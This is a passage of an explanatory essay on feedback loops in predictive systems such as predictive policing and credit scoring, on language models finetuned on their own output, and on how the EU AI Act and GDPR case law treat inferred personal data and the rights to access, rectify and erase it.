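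In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic simulation, based on crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol, a commercial prediction system, with two versions of the older practice of mapping past crimes. Over 300 simulated days, the crimes officers discovered each day helped determine the next day's patrols. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported crimes.

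On average, PredPol led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that Black and White neighbourhoods received. But the researchers concluded that its bias generally grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. That conclusion depends on how bias is measured, since in most scenarios the gap in police shares grew fastest under the map of the past month's crimes.

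Two of the findings complicate Custers's account. Simple crime maps also produced feedback, so a loop doesn't need sophisticated data mining. And in some scenarios, White neighbourhoods received a growing share of the police. A loop amplifies whatever pattern is in the records, whether or not that pattern harms people who are already disadvantaged.

### Models trained on their own output

With language models, researchers can test reuse directly by training a model on its own output and measuring whether a trait gets stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did this with seven traits, including superstitious optimism and a cynical view of human nature. They first trained a model to show a trait, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers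 counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the first generation's in the fourth round or later.

When the training text consisted of documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait, and in the rest it mostly persisted or faded. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. In one experiment with chat responses, increasing the number of initial examples from 24 to 26 turned amplification into decay. When a trait did get stronger, the text usually got worse, and one model with a superstitious trait ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

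Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer from each pair, gave a different result. The researchers marked answers from the latest model as better than answers from the original one. Traits could grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from the last, but they mostly stopped growing when every generation restarted from the original model.

These experiments concern the style and attitudes of language models, so they are weak evidence about credit scores. But they count against the idea that reuse alone causes amplification. It seems to matter more whether changes accumulate from round to round and go in the same direction. By analogy, a broker that recalculates every credit score from the original records might be safer than one that keeps adjusting last year's scores.

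Fresh data can also weaken a loop. Hardt considers language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If 10 per cent of each new training set is real, each round leaves 90 per cent of the error from the round before, so less than half of the initial error remains after seven rounds. This assumes unlimited data and real text without the error. New police records from a heavily patrolled area wouldn't help in the same way, because the patrols have already affected them.

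### Why the errors are hard to notice

An organisation usually finds out that its predictions are bad when they don't come true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why this check fails when predictions fulfil themselves. They imagine two police captains whose daily forecasts of crime hot spots are essentially random because of a software bug. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hot spots. The extra officers record more crime there, so the forecasts seem accurate and she trusts them more. The other captain uses the forecasts only to share difficult shifts more fairly among her officers, without changing how heavily they patrol any area. She sees that recorded crime doesn't match the forecasts and can tell the data scientists that something is wrong.

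The first captain's patrols may not have changed the amount of crime. King and Mertens distinguish predictions that affect the thing predicted from predictions that affect only how people measure it. Higher interest can make a borrower default, whereas extra patrols may only lead officers to record crimes they would otherwise have missed, but the prediction appears correct in both cases.

King and Mertens also distinguish two kinds of loop. In an outcome loop, which is the kind Custers has in mind, the results go back into the data and change later predictions. In a credibility loop, apparent success makes people rely more on the predictions, even if the predictions stay the same. Keeping inferred data out of later analyses could interrupt an outcome loop, but it would not stop the first captain from trusting the forecasts more each month.

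The most reliable test is to make predictions about some people or places without acting on those predictions. A bank could charge the ordinary interest rate to a random selection of the borrowers it has classed as risky and see how many default. King and Mertens acknowledge that organisations often want to use predictions before such a study is feasible. They then have to rely on comparing predictions with outcomes, even though self-fulfilling predictions look accurate in that comparison.

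### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The article does not prescribe a method, but filtering records as Ensign and colleagues propose would presumably be one option.

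As of December 2026, providers don't yet have to comply. EU legislators postponed the starting date for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. Its entries on policing concern assessments of individuals, such as someone's risk of offending, and do not mention forecasts of where crime will happen. Hot-spot prediction, the best-studied example of a feedback loop, may therefore fall outside the requirement. The requirement also doesn't cover a model that stays fixed after release, even if its input data contain more and more inferences. It would probably not help with Custers's own example either, because the broker's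 and insurer's systems are separate and neither has to learn from its own output.

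## Legal rights over inferred data

The GDPR gives people rights over the data that organisations hold about them, including rights to see it and correct mistakes. Custers argued in 2018 that these rights don't let people check whether an organisation's inferences about them are correct. To do that, a person would need the algorithm, the weight it gave to each piece of her data, and the data about other people used in the analysis. Few lawyers thought that organisations had to disclose any of these.

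He was only partly right, because "correctly" can mean two things. A woman whom X has recorded as a man knows that the entry is wrong without seeing any algorithm. She would need the algorithm to find out how X made the mistake, or to assess a prediction that she can't judge from her own knowledge, such as her risk of defaulting on a loan.

### What the wording covers

Custers and Vrabec examined each right and found that all of them apply to data that a controller obtained directly or indirectly. As the regulation is worded, the rights apply less consistently to inferred data and profiles.

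| Right (GDPR article) | What it lets a person do | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (12–14) | Learn who processes her data and why | Unclear | Partly |
| Access (15) | Get a copy of her data | Partly | Partly |
| Rectification (16) | Correct inaccurate data | No | No |
| Erasure (17) | Make a controller delete data | Yes | No |
| Restriction (18) | Make a controller set data aside | Only with an objection | Only with an objection |
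| Portability (20) | Take her data to another company | Probably not | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (21–22) | Stop some uses of her data and avoid some fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes |

Custers and Vrabec base access to inferred data on a passage in the GDPR's preamble that mentions diagnoses in medical records, which come from doctors, not patients. The "partly" entries for profiles refer to a duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. From this information, a person may get some idea of the categories a company uses without learning which one she is in. The right to data portability covers only data that a person "provided", and Custers warned in 2018 that a controller could narrow it further by inferring new data and deleting the originals.

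The right to erasure applies to inferred data, but its effect is limited. A controller that has already shared an inference only has to tell the recipients about the erasure request, and doesn't have to do that if it would take disproportionate effort. The controller may also be able to make the same prediction again from the data it keeps. Custers and Vrabec compare this with a municipality that deletes an entry by hand and gets it back overnight from a central government database. Deleting one person's data also makes little difference to a model that a company has already trained on data from thousands of other people.

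Their "no" for erasing profiles is hard to follow, because their reason holds only for profiles that have not been applied to an individual, and they say the article is about profiles that have been.

The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing. Otherwise, it applies when the controller relies on a public interest or its own legitimate interests, and the controller can often continue processing the data by showing that its interests are strong enough. Custers also thought in 2018 that objecting to profiling altogether may be "too rigorous". For example, someone who wants a bank to fix one score may not want to opt out of scoring.

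### Reading the rights by their purpose

Custers and Vrabec think the rights should cover more than a literal reading allows. The rights are meant to give people control over their data, but read literally, most of them cover only what goes into an analysis, not the analysis, its results or the decisions that follow. People would then get back only what they had supplied and learn nothing new.

That is an exaggeration, since even a narrow right of access could reveal unexpected data from trackers and data brokers. The argument is stronger for decisions. If a bank refuses a loan because of a score, the applicant can't contest that score when she can see only basic details such as her address.

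One of controllers' main objections to disclosing inferences is cost. Custers and Vrabec reply that a company able to extract an inference for its own decisions can also extract it for the person concerned. Another objection is that inferences may reveal trade secrets, since competitors could use them to work out how the software functions. Custers and Vrabec suggest giving general descriptions instead of technical detail, which most people couldn't use anyway. They add that a company's fear of revealing unpopular practices is no reason to refuse.

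The last objection is that explaining one person's profile may expose other people's data. Custers and Vrabec propose that data protection authorities, the national regulators, inspect the analysis as trusted third parties. These authorities can already investigate, but they cannot demand a correction on someone's behalf, so the GDPR would need an amendment.

The reply about cost is convincing for a stored score, but less so for an explanation of how a complicated model produced it. The reply about trade secrets depends on who decides what counts as a secret, and until recently that was mostly the controller. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, studied 30 European countries through desk research, a survey completed by 21 data protection authorities, and interviews with experts from seven privacy organisations. They found that controllers rarely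 or never provided most of the information that respondents thought people should get, and often cited trade secrets to block or limit requests. The study didn't survey controllers.

### A refused phone contract

The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union concerned a German credit agency of that name, which calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that the bank makes the final decision. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

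In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union then considered what a scored person is entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked the credit agency for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The agency added that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

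An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These items are nearly the same as those Custers listed in 2018.

The Court of Justice gave her less than that, but more than the agency had offered. It recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. A bare formula isn't intelligible enough to satisfy this right. The agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance whether she would have passed at another address. She can also see the credit profile. If the agency thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data,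 it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets prevent access was therefore unlawful.

CK still can't recalculate her score, so Custers's claim still holds for her. But a regulator or judge now can, which is close to what Custers and Vrabec proposed. The judgment also makes two entries in their table look too cautious. The Court confirmed access to the profile, and it remarked that data a controller generates itself fall under Article 14, the duty to inform people about data not obtained from them. The right to an explanation is narrower because it applies only to automated decisions with significant effects. If X has guessed a user's gender, the user can ask to see the guess, but probably not how X arrived at it.

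### Correcting a prediction

In *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, Häuselmann and Custers (2024) examine the right to rectification, for which the table has a plain "no". They derive from the case law a standard they call objective verifiability, which requires a person who wants to replace an entry to give objectively verifiable evidence that the new data are accurate. Most of the judgments they use concern facts such as a date of birth, and they acknowledge that inferences may be different. They identify three problems.

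A prediction is hard to verify because there is nothing yet to compare it with. Waiting doesn't always help. Suppose a controller gives a woman a 75 per cent chance of developing cancer within five years. If she stays healthy, the figure may still have been right, because a quarter of people with that risk would stay healthy too. Someone with access to many records could test the scores. If only 400 of 1,000 people with the same score fell ill, when about 750 should have, the scores were too high. Custers said in 2018 that this kind of check requires other people's data.

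The objectivity problem arises when only the person herself knows the truth, as when software infers her emotions from her face or voice. In one study that Häuselmann and Custers cite, eight commercial systems classified facial expressions with an accuracy of 48 to 62 per cent. If such a system labels a job applicant angry, she can say that she was nervous, but her word isn't objective evidence. More accurate software would lead to fewer of these disputes, but they would be just as hard to settle.

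The awareness problem is practical, because people can't correct an entry they don't know about and controllers often withhold inferred data as trade secrets. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, therefore treats access as a precondition for the other rights. This problem should shrink if controllers follow the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, but the ruling won't reduce the other two problems.

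Häuselmann and Custers hold that the right to rectification covers inferred data, which seems to contradict the table that Custers published the same year. The table is based on the wording of the right and the obstacles people face in using it. The later article is based on the right's purpose, which is to protect people from decisions based on inaccurate data, and a wrong inference can harm them as much as a wrong address. The wording may not be much of an obstacle either, since Article 16 refers to "inaccurate personal data" without excluding inferences. The practical conclusions of the two articles are largely the same, because Häuselmann and Custers also conclude that the right is ineffective for predictions.

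In the *SCHUFA* case, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court, suggested that people correct the data behind a score. Häuselmann and Custers object that accurate inputs don't make a prediction verifiable. A simpler objection is that a broker's old score can remain after an insurer has corrected the figure behind it, as in the earlier example of the wrong income.

In 2014 Hungary granted refugee status to an Iranian whose medical certificates stated that he had been born female and had a male gender identity, but the authorities registered him as female, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the Court ruled that the authorities must correct inaccurate data of this kind. They may ask for evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reasonable to require, but never for proof of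 surgery.

This standard is milder than the one Häuselmann and Custers had derived. The applicant has to show that the existing entry is inaccurate, and the ruling mentions only evidence that is reasonable to ask for. The ruling might help people whose gender a platform has guessed wrongly. However, it offers little to someone disputing a credit score, because the case concerned a public register and a trait the person could document.

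Häuselmann and Custers would shift the burden of proof to the controller. Under their proposed addition to Article 16, a person could contest an inference, and the controller would have to correct it or stop using it unless the controller showed that its own interests prevail. They expect this to make controllers demonstrate accuracy, but the test they propose is about interests, so a bank might win by showing how much it needs credit scores in general. The rule could also be too generous. A borrower with a bad but accurate score would have nothing to lose by contesting it, although they say elsewhere that a controller needn't change an accurate score just because someone dislikes it.

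### Opinions and fairness

According to Häuselmann and Custers, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue instead in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that inferences are opinions or assessments, which people cannot rectify under data protection law. Wachter and Mittelstadt rely on two judgments. In *YS* (2014), the Court refused to let applicants for residence permits use data protection law to correct the legal analysis in their files. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an exam candidate's answers are personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to rectification to improve them afterwards.

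Häuselmann and Custers reply that both limits follow from the context. Wrong answers in an exam are accurate data about what the candidate knew. The Court also said in *Nowak* that opinions about a person are personal data, and if the right can cover an examiner's assessment, they see no reason to exclude a machine's. They seem correct about the scope of the right. But they also accept that nobody can use the right to change a value judgment, and that value judgments, assessments and facts are hard to tell apart; "high credit risk", for example, could be any of the three.

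Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right to reasonable inferences to fill the gap. It would cover inferences that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and used in important decisions. The controller would have to disclose, among other things, whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Häuselmann and Custers expect controllers to say that they are, since saying otherwise would mean admitting they broke the law. That concern is fair, but their own proposal also relies on controllers to report on themselves. Both proposals would work better if a regulator checked the controllers' answers.

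Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, in *The Prediction Society* (2023), doubt that accuracy is the issue. A prediction about the future is not yet true or false, so they would ask whether it is fair and whether it causes unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers answer that accuracy in data protection law depends on purpose, under the *Nowak* judgment, rather than on being true or false. A prediction used to recommend a film can therefore be much less accurate than one used to decide on a loan. They think the main problem is that nobody has specified how accurate predictions must be.

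The two sides may be closer than this exchange suggests, because deciding how many creditworthy people a bank may wrongly reject requires judging what is fair to them. Matsumi and Solove's question also covers correct predictions. If an insurer has worked out that a customer has an illness she kept to herself, there is nothing to rectify. Custers started from this situation in 2012.

### Data that reveal something sensitive

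The GDPR has a stricter rule for some withheld traits. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, and data about health or sexual orientation, subject to exceptions such as explicit consent. Two judgments extend the prohibition to data that reveal these traits only indirectly.

*OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online, including the names of partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name falls under Article 9 because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the order details as health data, even though it was only probable that the customers were buying for themselves.

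These judgments come close to the narrow ban on particular predictions that Custers's 2012 article left out. A shop that uses purchases to identify pregnant customers would now struggle to argue that it holds only shopping data. The limits of the rule remain unclear. Facebook likes can predict sexual orientation, so a very broad reading would turn almost any large dataset into sensitive data. The list in Article 9 is also closed. It doesn't include income, credit risk or gender, and Häuselmann and Custers note that it doesn't include emotion data as such.

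### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The changes are not yet law, and as of October 2026 the European Parliament had not settled its position.

The proposal would affect inferred data mainly by changing the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's version, the same record could be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for one that can't. If a broker sold a file of predictions that listed people by code number, the law might then not cover the file for some of its buyers. Keeping the current definition, as the member states want, would avoid this.

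The Commission also wants to let controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court already ruled in March 2026 that a controller may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. That ruling shouldn't affect someone who wants to see her profile, but the Commission's broader proposal might if she wants the profile as evidence in a dispute with her employer.

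### Accountability and design

Custers's own remedies from 2012 depend less on individuals making requests. He thought limits on access to data were becoming harder to enforce as databases and networks were linked together, so he preferred rules on how data is used, with organisations held accountable afterwards. He combined these rules with "solutions in code", meaning data mining software with legal and ethical limits built in from the start.

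Holding organisations accountable for how they use predictions of undisclosed traits helps when the harm comes from a decision. An insurer, for example, would have to justify raising a premium because of a predicted illness. Accountability helps less when someone objects to the trait being known at all, because limits on what an employer may do with the knowledge don't remove it. Custers didn't apply the idea to feedback loops, but it could cover them if organisations had to record where each value came from. An insurer that knew a broker's score already included income might then notice that it was counting income twice.

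Privacy-preserving data mining techniques protect different things. A method by Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas, which Custers cites, lets two organisations analyse their combined databases without showing each other the records, but the resulting model may still predict who is ill. Other techniques do address undisclosed traits by hiding sensitive attributes or the inferred results, although a company that wants the prediction has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. None of these techniques does much about feedback. If police patrols have distorted the crime records, analysing those records confidentially doesn't correct the distortion.

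Discrimination-aware data mining deals with proxies. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, whom Custers also cites, describe a method that adjusts a model's probabilities until two groups receive favourable decisions equally often. If a lender's model approved 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the method would move both rates towards the middle. To do this, the lender needs to know each person's group, at least in the data it uses to build the model. This is awkward for Custers, because correcting unequal treatment may require the attribute that people declined to give. He accepted this in a later article with Indrė Žliobaitė, *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination in data-driven decision models* (2016).

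The same adjustment could weaken a feedback loop between groups, since more even decisions would produce less lopsided data for the next round. But it wouldn't help a single customer whose wrong income figure keeps coming back through a broker's score. Article 19 of the GDPR is more useful to her. It requires a controller that corrects an entry to tell those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, though it doesn't expressly require the recipients to recalculate anything.
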